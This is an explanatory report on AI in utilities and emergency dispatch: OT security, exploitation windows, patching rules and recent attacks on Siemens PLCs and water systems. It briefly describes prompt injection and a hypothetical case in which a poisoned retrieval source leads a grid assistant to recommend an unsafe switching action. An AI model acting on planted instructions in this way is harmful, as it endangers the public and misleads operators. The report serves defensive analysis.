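# Vulnerability and Exposure of AI in Critical Infrastructure: Utilities and Emergency Services

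## Where AI runs in utilities and emergency services

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. Standard examples are electricity, water supply, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI security from Australia's science agency CSIRO, adds that these systems depend on one another, contain a lot of old equipment and tolerate little failure. Much the same is true of emergency communications centers (ECCs), where staff answer emergency calls and send responders. Power companies, water companies and ECCs have all begun using AI.

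Most of the recorded uses are fairly routine. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, adds weather forecasting, vegetation control, and demand response, in which customers shift their consumption to suit the grid. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much further AI use extends. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of all their AI uses (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Presumably the commission had no such list. The utilities' own records may also be incomplete. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system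 had read and done, or why.

### Operational technology and office IT

A utility's information technology (IT) consists of the office computers that handle billing, e-mail and payroll. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and valves. The control system is the part of OT that keeps a physical process within set limits, and it includes the controllers, the sensors and the screens that operators watch. At a drinking water plant, a ten-minute failure of the billing server delays some bills, while a failure of the same length in the controller that sets the chlorine dose may let water keep flowing with the wrong dose.

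Most of the differences listed in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follow from this. Office security programs typically protect the confidentiality of information first, then its integrity, then its availability. In OT, safety comes first, availability second and confidentiality last, and NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Many OT processes run continuously, so an owner often can't restart a machine at will and has to plan a stoppage days or weeks ahead. Controllers move much less data than office networks, but they may have to respond within a fixed time every time, while an office network can tolerate some delay.

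Office hardware lasts three to five years, while OT components last about 10 to 15 and a whole OT system can run for over 20. Older devices often lack encryption, password protection or error logs, and may not have enough memory to add them. These gaps mattered less when the equipment was isolated and used proprietary protocols. Utilities have since connected much of it to ordinary networks to allow remote access and collect data, and those connections can also carry data to AI systems.

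Some plants with dangerous processes, mostly chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites, also have a separate safety system. Its sensors and logic bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold, whatever the control system is doing. Engineers used to keep the safety system physically separate from everything else, but some newer designs let it communicate with the control system. As long as the two stay independent, the safety system should still respond when a bad decision in the control system, by a person or a model, pushes a reading past the threshold.

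An ECC doesn't fit neatly into the division between IT and OT. Its computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software, which records incidents and assigns police, fire and ambulance units, resembles office IT in most respects and controls no physical equipment. Like OT, however, it must run at all hours, and lives are at risk if it stops.

### AI at each level of a plant

Engineers commonly draw a utility's computers as a stack called the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the head office at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* places AI uses on that stack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published the guidance on December 3, 2025. The guidance's table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it shows where AI can be used but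 not how common it is there.

Level 0 holds the field devices, which in the water plant are the chlorine probe and the dosing pump. The guidance puts no model at this level, but models train on data from these devices and later monitor it for deviations.

Level 1 contains the local controllers, typically programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged computers that read sensors and control equipment at one site. Some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally, balance loads or help keep the process in a known safe state.

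At level 2, supervisory software gathers readings from the controllers and shows them to operators. A model can search those readings for early signs of equipment failure, such as a dosing pump drawing slightly more current each week, and alert the operator.

Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements. Models at this level can predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. The agencies give a fictional example of a maintenance model for an industrial generator, which aims to warn of a failure 30 days in advance and cut downtime by 25%. They warn that the owner could replace parts too early, which is expensive but not dangerous.

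Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Companies may use AI there to streamline office workflows or to compare data from OT and IT for signs of an intrusion.

"AI" covers a lot of ground in all this. The agencies and the New York commission use the same definition, which takes in any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. A forecasting tool that a utility has run for fifteen years could qualify. Three kinds of system need separating:

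- A predictive model learns from past data and returns a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand or "normal" versus "abnormal".
- A language model takes a request in ordinary words and composes an answer. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.
- An agent is software that uses models to decide on steps and then carries them out.

According to CISA and its partners, predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The table also lists agents at levels 4 and 5. This makes sense because OT controllers must respond the same way each time, and a language model may not. Language models can also hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, and the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"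 in OT.

The boundary is already less tidy than it appears in the table. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization, presents an assistant in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) that lets control-room staff ask about grid alarms in plain English. Alarms and live network data belong to the lower levels, so EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model, and the whole tool can run on a local computer with no internet connection. EPRI claims that the design eliminates hallucinations, a very strong claim for which the slides give no test results. A 2026 update has the assistant suggest basic actions as well as explain alarms.

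### Advice and action

Whether a model advises or acts probably matters more than its level. The maintenance model at level 3 advises a person, who decides what to do, while a load-balancing model inside a PLC changes the process directly. CISA and its partners urge caution with models that act because a problem can escalate before any operator notices it. These models also have to meet the controller's timing, unlike a model that produces a weekly maintenance list.

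The larger deployments described in public are mostly on the advising side. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, discusses machine learning for forecasts and for real-time recommendations to operators. California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone further and runs several agents in production. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes the work: power companies across much of the western US send CAISO more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service, plus 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes roughly 40 hours of analyst time. The agents go through the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes each night and flag anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority. (Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO, so this is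 a vendor's account of its own product.)

The system does in minutes an analysis that took a team 40 hours, but it saves that time only if reviewers don't redo all of the work. On an ordinary night, its reading of a routine request is therefore likely to stand, which may weaken the reviewers' final authority.

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally normal. The person on shift, who is tired, short of time and working from incomplete information, accepts the recommendation. The assistant has then caused a breaker to be switched without controlling it directly. Each step is ordinary, and the scenario is a good reason not to treat human approval as a complete safeguard.

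The use of AI that can modify control also looks set to grow. According to the joint guidance, suppliers will probably sell more devices with such AI built in. The guidance's protective advice, which NSA (2025) condensed for operators, includes integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### The path of an emergency call

US emergency operators answer about 240 million calls a year, according to Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. A digital network is replacing the older analog 911 network at different speeds in different states. *Next Generation 911 for Telecommunicators*, an official guide for call-takers, describes how the digital network handles a call. The caller's phone company passes the call to a dedicated emergency network. Routing software then uses location data to pick the right emergency communications center (ECC), and the center's equipment connects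 the caller to a call-taker.

Cell tower coverage doesn't follow ECC boundaries, so a call sometimes reaches the wrong center, which then transfers it. The call-taker asks what has happened. According to Zetron's *Public Safety Dispatch Centers 102*, a supplier's primer, if the incident needs a response, the call-taker enters it into the CAD system, which recommends units based on its location and type. A dispatcher directs the units to the scene and monitors their progress. The call-taker and the dispatcher are different people in large centers, but one person may do both jobs in small ones, according to *Introduction to the Types of 911 Professionals and Their Roles*.

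AI can enter at several points along this path, most of which appear in CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025). Before a call-taker picks up, a voice assistant can sort or handle non-emergency calls. During the call, software can transcribe, translate and flag keywords such as "shooting". Afterward, other software can review how staff handled the call. Gunshot detectors and wildfire sensors can raise an alert without a caller. CISA describes all this as decision support, and the Independent Tribune found that AI answers 911 calls directly only in rare circumstances. Still, the CAD recommendation depends on the location and incident type entered, so if the call-taker took the address from a faulty transcript, the ambulance crew receives the same error.

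### Flaws, attacks and reach

Suppose the software in the water plant's chlorine PLC has a flaw that lets anyone who can send the PLC a message change the dose limit without a password. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in code, configuration or a model that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using it. A patch is the supplier's corrected software, which removes the flaw once the plant installs it.

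The attack surface is every point at which an attacker can put data or commands into a system or take information out. For this plant it includes the PLC's network port, the engineers' laptops, the supplier's remote-maintenance link and the signal from the chlorine probe. Exposure is the part of that surface that a given attacker can reach. If the PLC accepts messages only from inside the plant, a stranger on the internet can't reach it directly, but a contractor with a laptop on site can. If somebody then connects the PLC to the internet to avoid driving in on weekends, the exposure increases greatly but the vulnerability doesn't change. Blocking the connection again reduces the exposure without fixing the flaw.

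AI can change both vulnerability and exposure. A model is one more component that may have flaws, and it needs data, which often means a new connection. CISA and its partners point out that some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access to work.

An attack on AI targets the model. In false data injection, the attacker alters measurements so that a system draws a wrong conclusion about the physical process. For example, an attacker could alter the plant's chlorine readings so that an anomaly detector finds nothing unusual. The equivalent against a language model is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. In an attack with AI, the attacker uses the model as a tool, for instance to scout a target, write a convincing e-mail to an engineer or adapt an exploit to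 a different device. CISA warns ECCs about both kinds of attack and gives deepfakes (forged audio or video) and spoofing (forged identities) as examples of attacks with AI.

Thapa and colleagues find this division insufficient because it doesn't capture how a failure spreads from one system to the next, and because real incidents can involve both sides. In their grid scenario, for example, the attacker might well use AI to prepare the material that misleads the assistant. Their criticism is fair, but the division still helps a utility decide what to worry about. A utility that installs no AI has no model of its own to attack, but its 20-year-old PLC is as much a target as any other for attackers who use AI.

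## The exploitation window and why control systems cannot close it quickly

The chlorine PLC's password flaw may be in the code for years before anyone can exploit it. Six dates matter in the history of such a flaw. The dates below are invented.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The supplier ships the faulty code | May 2014 |
| A researcher finds the flaw and tells the supplier | January 12, 2026 |
| The supplier releases a patch | April 1, 2026 |
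| The supplier publishes a description of the flaw | April 1, 2026 |
| An attacker has a working exploit | April 13, 2026 |
| The plant installs the patch | October 5, 2026 |

The exploitation window is the time when an attacker can exploit the flaw in a running system. It opens with the first usable attack and closes when the plant installs the fix or puts an equivalent protection in place. Here it lasts 175 days, from April 13 to October 5.

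The window can open before the supplier knows about the flaw, as it would have if a criminal group had found the flaw in 2025 and kept it secret. It can also close without a patch. If the plant had cut all network access to the PLC on April 20, no remote attacker could have used the flaw after that, although it stayed in the code until October. Engineers call this kind of protection a compensating control. Many are only partial, and make an attack less likely without closing the window.

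Outsiders rarely know when an exploitation window opens. Public statistics record the first attack noticed and reported, which may come weeks after the first working exploit, so windows probably open earlier than the recorded dates.

### Slow repair and lasting harm

The claim that critical infrastructure "cannot tolerate" an exploitation window can mean that the operator cannot install the fix quickly, or that nobody can undo the harm done in the meantime. Some systems have only one of these problems. Operators who cannot install fixes quickly need compensating controls, or spare equipment that lets staff update one machine while another does the work. Where the harm cannot be undone, the system needs protection that still works after an attack has succeeded.

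A protective relay measures the current on a power line and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if there is a fault. To update it, the utility usually has to take it out of service, make sure a backup relay covers the line (or switch the line off), and then check that the updated relay still trips at the right settings. If an attacker makes the relay ignore a fault, the current can wreck a large transformer, which may take a year or more to replace. A false trip on one line is less serious because an operator can close the breaker again, though many false trips at once could cause a blackout.

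The server that runs an emergency center's CAD software is easier to update. A center with two servers can update the standby machine, switch over to it and then update the other. A small center with one server has to pick a quiet hour and dispatch by radio and paper during the update. But even a three-day window is serious, because sending an ambulance to the wrong address can cause permanent harm within minutes.

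A demand-forecasting model mostly has neither problem. The utility can switch it off and go back to a simpler forecast, such as last week's demand corrected for temperature, probably within hours. A bad forecast usually costs money, because the grid operator has to buy the missing power at short notice. It becomes dangerous when reserves are low, or when other software acts on the forecast without a person checking it. So the claim about infrastructure is too broad, and an operator has to judge each component separately.

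### Why patches wait

An office computer can often install a patch overnight, and staff can remove it if something breaks. NIST's guide to OT security describes a longer process for control systems, in which both the application's supplier and its user test a patch thoroughly before installation. Some systems also need revalidation afterward.

The plant may first have to wait for a supplier to approve the patch for the chlorine PLC. The company that built the plant's control system may not be the one that made the PLC, and it may support only the software versions it has approved. If the plant installs the patch without that approval, it may have no support when dosing fails.

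Engineers then test the patch on a spare PLC, if they have one, to check that the controller still reads the probe, drives the pump and responds in time. If the device is part of a safety system, it was approved with the old software, so they may have to repeat some of the safety tests.

The plant then has to find a suitable time to restart the controller, because dosing stops during the restart unless a second dosing line can take over. A water plant might find one within a few weeks, while a large power station may wait for its next planned maintenance outage, which can be months away. This wait mostly adds to the testing time, since there is little point in booking an outage for a patch that hasn't passed its tests.

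Some devices never receive a patch. OT equipment often stays in service after its supplier ends support, and sometimes after the supplier goes out of business. The window then stays open until the owner replaces the device or finds an adequate compensating control.

Much of this caution is reasonable. A faulty patch can stop chlorine dosing just as an attacker can, so the operator has to weigh a possible attack over the next few months against a possible failure on the night of the update. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the industrial security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says that patching at an attacker's pace "has never been available" for OT.

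### The grid's 35-day steps

The US has a binding patching rule for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards, and NERC's *CIP-007-6* sets out the steps:

1. The utility keeps a list of the sources, usually suppliers, that release security patches for its equipment.
2. At least once every 35 days, it evaluates the newly released patches to see which ones apply.
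3. Within 35 days of completing that evaluation, it installs each applicable patch, writes a dated mitigation plan or revises an existing plan. The plan has to state what the utility will do about the flaw and by when.
4. It carries out the plan by the stated date, unless its own senior manager for these standards, or a delegate, approves a revision or an extension.

If a supplier releases a patch just after one evaluation, nearly 70 days can pass before the utility must install it or write a plan. The standard sets no maximum duration for the plan, so it limits how long a utility can take to decide what to do but doesn't limit the exploitation window.

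The patching requirement covers systems classified as high or medium impact under NERC's criteria, along with some associated equipment. Utilities with only low-impact systems are exempt, as are nuclear plant systems covered by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules. Because it is a grid standard, the requirement doesn't apply to water plants or emergency centers.

The rule also addresses only flaws for which somebody has released a patch, as *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) points out. The paper, from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, recommends that utilities look for other flaws too. A writer at Energy Central, an industry site, complains that the 35-day deadline is the same whether a flaw poses a high risk or none. A uniform deadline is easy to audit, but it makes utilities use scarce testing time and outages on flaws that hardly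 matter.

### The four questions in BOD 26-04

CISA took nearly the opposite approach on June 10, 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, ranks flaws by four questions:

- Can an attacker reach the device from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the device?

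The answers lead to a deadline of 3, 14 or 60 days, or to "fix on system upgrade". According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the last of these means waiting for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. A flaw with the worst answer to all four questions gets three days, and the agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in. CISA's stated reason for the hurry is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. (A patch can show attackers where the flaw was.)

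The directive binds only federal civilian agencies and excludes national security systems. Those agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the deadlines. A CISA official told AFCEA, a military communications association, that CISA's authority extends no further, though it "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to follow the same approach. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a standard for every organization.

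A water plant could not realistically approve, test and install a PLC patch in three days. The directive's four questions are more useful than its deadlines. Ampyx Cyber observes that exposure is the only one of the four that an owner controls. A plant can't change whether an exploit is easy to automate, but it can take the PLC off the internet the same day, and Inside Privacy notes that doing so can change the deadline. The directive in effect gives credit for a compensating control, which is often the only fast measure an OT operator has.

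### Flaws in trained models

Both rules work best when a supplier can release something to install. That is usually possible for the ordinary software around an AI model. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 28 flaws in AI products among those that attackers began exploiting in the first half of 2026. The products included model-building tools, gateways and agents, and their developers can correct the code as they would in any other program. (Garrity works at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data.)

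By contrast, engineers cannot fix a flaw in the model itself by deleting or rewriting a line of code. Suppose the water plant's anomaly detector learned from years of readings in which an aging chlorine probe drifted slowly, so it now treats every slow drift as normal. An attacker who shifts the readings slowly enough goes unnoticed. The mistake is spread across the numbers that training adjusted, often millions of them.

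Engineers can retrain the model with examples of malicious drift. But retraining changes many of the model's weights at once, and the new version may miss something that the old one caught, or raise so many false alarms that operators start to ignore it. The engineers therefore have to repeat the whole set of tests. Even then, they learn only that the model fails less often on the cases they tried. By contrast, they can confirm directly whether a patch has added a missing password check to a PLC. If the supplier tuned a separate model for each plant, no single update will suit every customer.

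Some of these flaws may not be fixable within the model. If an aging probe and a patient attacker can produce the same readings, training on that probe's data cannot teach the model to tell them apart. The plant needs other evidence, such as a second probe or a laboratory sample.

A flaw with no patch doesn't necessarily leave a long window, because the operator can switch the detector off and rely on fixed alarm limits. This takes minutes if the plant has kept those limits working. The window can then be shorter than for a flaw whose patch must wait for an outage.

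The law firm Wiley notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. NERC's tracking step applies to equipment that can be updated and has a source of patches. If nobody releases a patch for the detector, a utility could fully meet the patching requirement without ever considering the detector's blind spot.

### How the risk grows with time

A simple formula shows what a long window costs. Let *h* be the chance that an attacker successfully exploits the flaw at one site on a given day, and *W* the length of the window in days. The chance of getting through one day safely is 1 − *h*. If the days are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *W* times, which for small *h* is very close to e^(−*hW*). The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore

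P = 1 − e^(−*hW*)

With the chlorine PLC's window of 175 days and an invented *h* of 0.1% per day, *hW* is 0.175 and P is about 16%. A grid utility could have a window of the same length if it took 70 days to write a mitigation plan and gave itself another 105 to carry it out.

Now suppose a compensating control, such as blocking most remote access, cuts *h* tenfold to 0.01%. *P* falls to about 1.7%. *P* depends only on the product of *h* and *W*, so the plant could get the same result by leaving the access open and installing the patch in 17.5 days. Blocking access is the more practical option for most plants, because few could patch that quickly.

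If an authority is responsible for 100 independent sites, the chance that an attacker succeeds at one or more of them is 1 − e^(−100*hW*).

| Daily chance *h* | Window *W* | One site | At least one of 100 sites | Average number of sites hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 175 days | 16% | over 99.99% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 175 days | 1.7% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3 days | 0.3% | 26% | 0.3 |

Even if the risk looks small to each plant manager, it can be nearly certain that an attack will succeed somewhere in the country. The tenfold cut lowers the expected number of damaged sites from 16 to fewer than two but still leaves an 83% chance of at least one successful attack.

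Real sites aren't independent, because many plants buy the same PLC and some share a remote-maintenance supplier. One campaign can therefore reach many of them at once. In the extreme case where the attacker gets either all 100 sites or none, the average is still 16, but there is a 16% chance of losing all 100. That is probably worse than 16 scattered failures, since repair crews and spare parts are limited.

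The daily chance isn't constant either. It may be close to zero for months and then jump when somebody publishes an exploit, in which case the sum of the daily chances replaces *hW*. AI can also raise it. According to a CISA alert of November 30, 2026, described by Ampyx Cyber, new attack tools built on AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. In the formula, this raises *h* without changing *W*.

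Nobody knows *h* for a particular PLC, so the formula is better for comparing protective measures than for predicting attacks. It also leaves out how much harm an attack would do, and a 0.3% chance of losing the dispatch server may well be worse than a 16% chance of a bad demand forecast.

### How soon attackers arrive

Three measurements from 2026 differ widely on the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's average of three days. Garrity's median is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a median of 272 days, with 47% of flaws taking more than a year.

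The gap comes largely from what each counted. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. Its figures seem to describe newly disclosed flaws, which would exclude any that attackers first exploit two years after disclosure.

Heaton used all 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalog and appears to have measured each gap up to the date CISA listed the flaw. This probably inflates the median, because the catalog began only in 2021. A flaw published in 2015 would show a gap of at least five years, even if attackers used it in 2016.

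Garrity looked for the earliest evidence of exploitation of each of 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's own list in the first half of 2026. This method seems the best of the three for this purpose, but a third of the flaws were in software for managing websites, and those are weak evidence about PLCs.

The spread is more informative than the median. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's report, gives the following breakdown:

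| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years later | 19% |
| More than 4 years later | 11% |

The newest and oldest flaws in the table both put OT at risk. No patching schedule, however fast, protects against the 23% that attackers were using by the day of publication. A flaw that is four years old may still be present in a PLC without supplier support, whereas an office has usually replaced its computers by then.

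Defenders take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days to patch other flaws, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The data, from February 2026, cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Tenable, a security company, interprets Verizon's 2026 breach report as showing that organizations are getting slower at patching exploited flaws.

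Neither of these isolates OT, which probably takes longer to patch because of the approvals, tests and outages described above. The 87-day median for patching and Garrity's 80-day median for exploitation come from different sets of flaws, so they don't show that patching nearly keeps pace with exploitation. They do suggest that a 175-day delay is too long for a flaw that attackers want to use, because more than half of the flaws on VulnCheck's list had been exploited by then.

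### The objection that attackers use few flaws

These times describe only flaws that attackers exploited. As far as anyone can tell, most flaws are never exploited. Garrity puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones at 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A water plant may therefore question whether to risk an interruption to fix a flaw that attackers will almost certainly ignore.

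The 1.4% figure is the 495 flaws divided by all flaws published in the same six months, which implies a total of roughly 35,000. About 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year, so the two groups only partly overlap. The ratio does not measure the chance that attackers will eventually use a flaw published in 2026, which nobody can know yet.

CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%, when VulnCheck counted them. The count can only rise as the flaws age.

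The ratio has also fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but the reason offers operators little comfort. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45% because people and programs were finding many more of them.

Counts of exploitation also depend on where people look for it. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA's catalog listed only 12 of those 61. Detection is probably worse in OT because many older devices keep no useful logs.

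Even a small chance per flaw can add up across many flaws. If we generously treat the 1.4% as the chance that attackers somewhere use any given flaw, and assume the flaws are independent, then for a plant with 50 unpatched flaws, there is about a 51% chance that attackers somewhere are using at least one of them. Whether they use it against that plant depends heavily on whether they can reach it.

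The objection is valid against a policy of patching every flaw at the same speed. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, likewise find that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws. This favors CISA's four questions over NERC's uniform 35 days, but it doesn't justify leaving a flaw open once attackers are using it and can reach the device.

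### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI is one reason why the number of known flaws is growing. The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and reports them to the volunteers and companies who maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and the figures for November 2, 2026 measure quite different things:

| Count | What it can show |
|---|---|
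| 37,966 candidate flaws | How much the models flag; people have checked only a minority |
| 6,009 confirmed out of 6,376 reviewed | Accuracy in the reviewed group (94.2%), counting duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix |
| 5,087 reported to maintainers | Work handed to 680 projects, including some unchecked reports |
| 629 patched upstream | A fix exists, but users may not have installed it |

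Critics cite a lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that maintainers had received 4,866 others that were not marked "fixed".

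According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, the 629 include the 217 as well as flaws that maintainers fixed without the ledger entry changing. The larger number is the better measure of available fixes, but it is still only about 12% of the reported flaws. Many of the reports are recent, so maintainers have had little time to act on them.

Some reports also turn out to be wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. One project can't establish how accurate the reports are overall, but it shows why the number of candidate vulnerabilities is a poor measure of danger.

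There is little sign so far that attackers prefer flaws found with AI. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the share for published flaws overall. Many of these flaws are new, so the share may grow.

For OT, the ledger matters mainly because device makers build open-source components into their products. The ledger includes a library for OPC UA, a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. When the library's maintainers release a fix, a device maker still has to add the new version to its own software, test it and release an update. Only then can a water plant begin its approvals and tests and look for a day when it can stop the pump. Anthropic's count of 629 goes only as far as the maintainers' release of a fix.

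## Vulnerable and reachable: what recent attacks on utilities show

Vulnerability and exposure vary independently, so each of the water plant's devices falls into one of four cases.

| | An outsider can reach it from the internet | It is isolated from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a known flaw | Anyone with an exploit can attack from another country | An attacker has to get into the plant's network first |
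| The code has no known flaw | An attacker can still log in if the plant never changed the factory password | An attacker needs a way in, and then a new flaw or a stolen password |

A fully patched controller can be an easier target than an unpatched one if the plant never changed its factory login settings. Many controllers ship with no password, or with one that anyone can look up in the manual, so an attacker can log in as an engineer would. Patching doesn't fix this. Staff have to set a new password on the controller and then update every screen and laptop that connects to it.

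Controllers with many flaws and no outside connection are probably common in OT. BeyondMachines, a security news site, describes a CISA notice that listed more than 60 flaws in the Siemens S7-1500 family of PLCs. The flaws came from third-party components in Siemens's software, and no patch existed at the time. The site advised keeping the controllers off the internet and other outside networks.

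The previous section's *h*, the chance of a successful attack on a given day, depends on both reachability and vulnerability. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker reaches the device that day, and *s* the chance that the attack then succeeds, so *h* = *r* × *s*. Patching the device lowers *s*, and disconnecting it lowers *r*. The numbers below are invented.

| State of the PLC | *r* | *s* | *h* | Chance of a successful attack in 175 days |
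|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and reachable | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Patched and reachable, strong password | 0.2% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Patched and reachable, factory password | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Flawed, off the internet | 0.02% | 50% | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Patched, off the internet, strong password | 0.02% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

By these numbers, patching and disconnecting are equally effective if both are in place for all 175 days, but only disconnection can start today. The 0.02% that remains after disconnection represents attackers who get in another way, such as through the supplier's maintenance link.

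### The Siemens campaign

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an August 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US energy department (DOE) and the US environmental regulator (EPA), gives the clearest recent account of how attackers get in. The attackers used internet scanning services to find Siemens PLCs that were open to the internet or poorly separated from it. They then exploited known flaws, or logged in where the owner had left the factory settings in place or set up only minimal protection.

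Both kinds of target are in the reachable column of the first table. The agencies don't separate attacks that used flaws from those that used weak passwords, so we can't tell how many of these controllers a patch would have protected.

The attackers in this campaign used AI to write attack scripts from public information about the controllers, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. According to the agencies, using AI this way greatly reduces the skill and time needed for a working attack on a control system. It also lets attackers quickly revise a script when a defense blocks it.

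The agencies report no physical effect and judge that the attackers were scouting and refining their tools to disrupt infrastructure later. But the attackers were writing to the controllers' memory as well as reading it. In the chlorine PLC, that memory would hold values such as the dose limit, so an attacker with this access could already change the dose.

The targeted models include the S7-1500 and some controllers made for safety systems. If a plant has connected its safety system to the control network, as some newer designs allow, the same attacker could reach both.

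### Changed water pressure and a four-day shutdown

Other attacks that month did have physical effects. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on US water systems. In some towns the hackers affected the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, since dirty groundwater can seep into leaky pipes when pressure drops. The disruption appears to have been limited.

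Sabin links these attacks to a government warning from the previous week about an AI-generated script. The script targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. That makes it plausible that AI helped, but it doesn't establish that the hackers used the script in any particular town.

At about the same time, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin cites, Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The wider power supply was unaffected. Nobody has said publicly what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers accessed, so the case can't be placed in the table. No role for AI has been established. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin, with medium confidence, that the same group carried out the British and American attacks.

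The suspicion of Iran follows a warning CISA issued earlier in the year about attacks on PLCs by hackers tied to that country (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*). The Siemens advisory does not name a country.

Ampyx Cyber cites another incident, involving a Canadian water valve, as evidence that attackers target reachable devices more than unpatched ones.

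Four days is a long stoppage by the industry's own account. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. The same survey suggests that incidents are becoming more common. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the largest one-year jump that SANS has recorded. Zorz puts the increase at 1.7 times and says that detection has become slower. An "incident" in such a survey need not involve any physical effect, and organizations that have just had one may be more willing to answer it.

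The known cases may also overstate how far attackers depend on exposed devices. Governments and scanning companies can see which controllers are open to the internet, and changed water pressure is hard to hide. A careful group inside an isolated network could go unnoticed for years, particularly if the devices keep no logs.

### Old flaws, faster attacks

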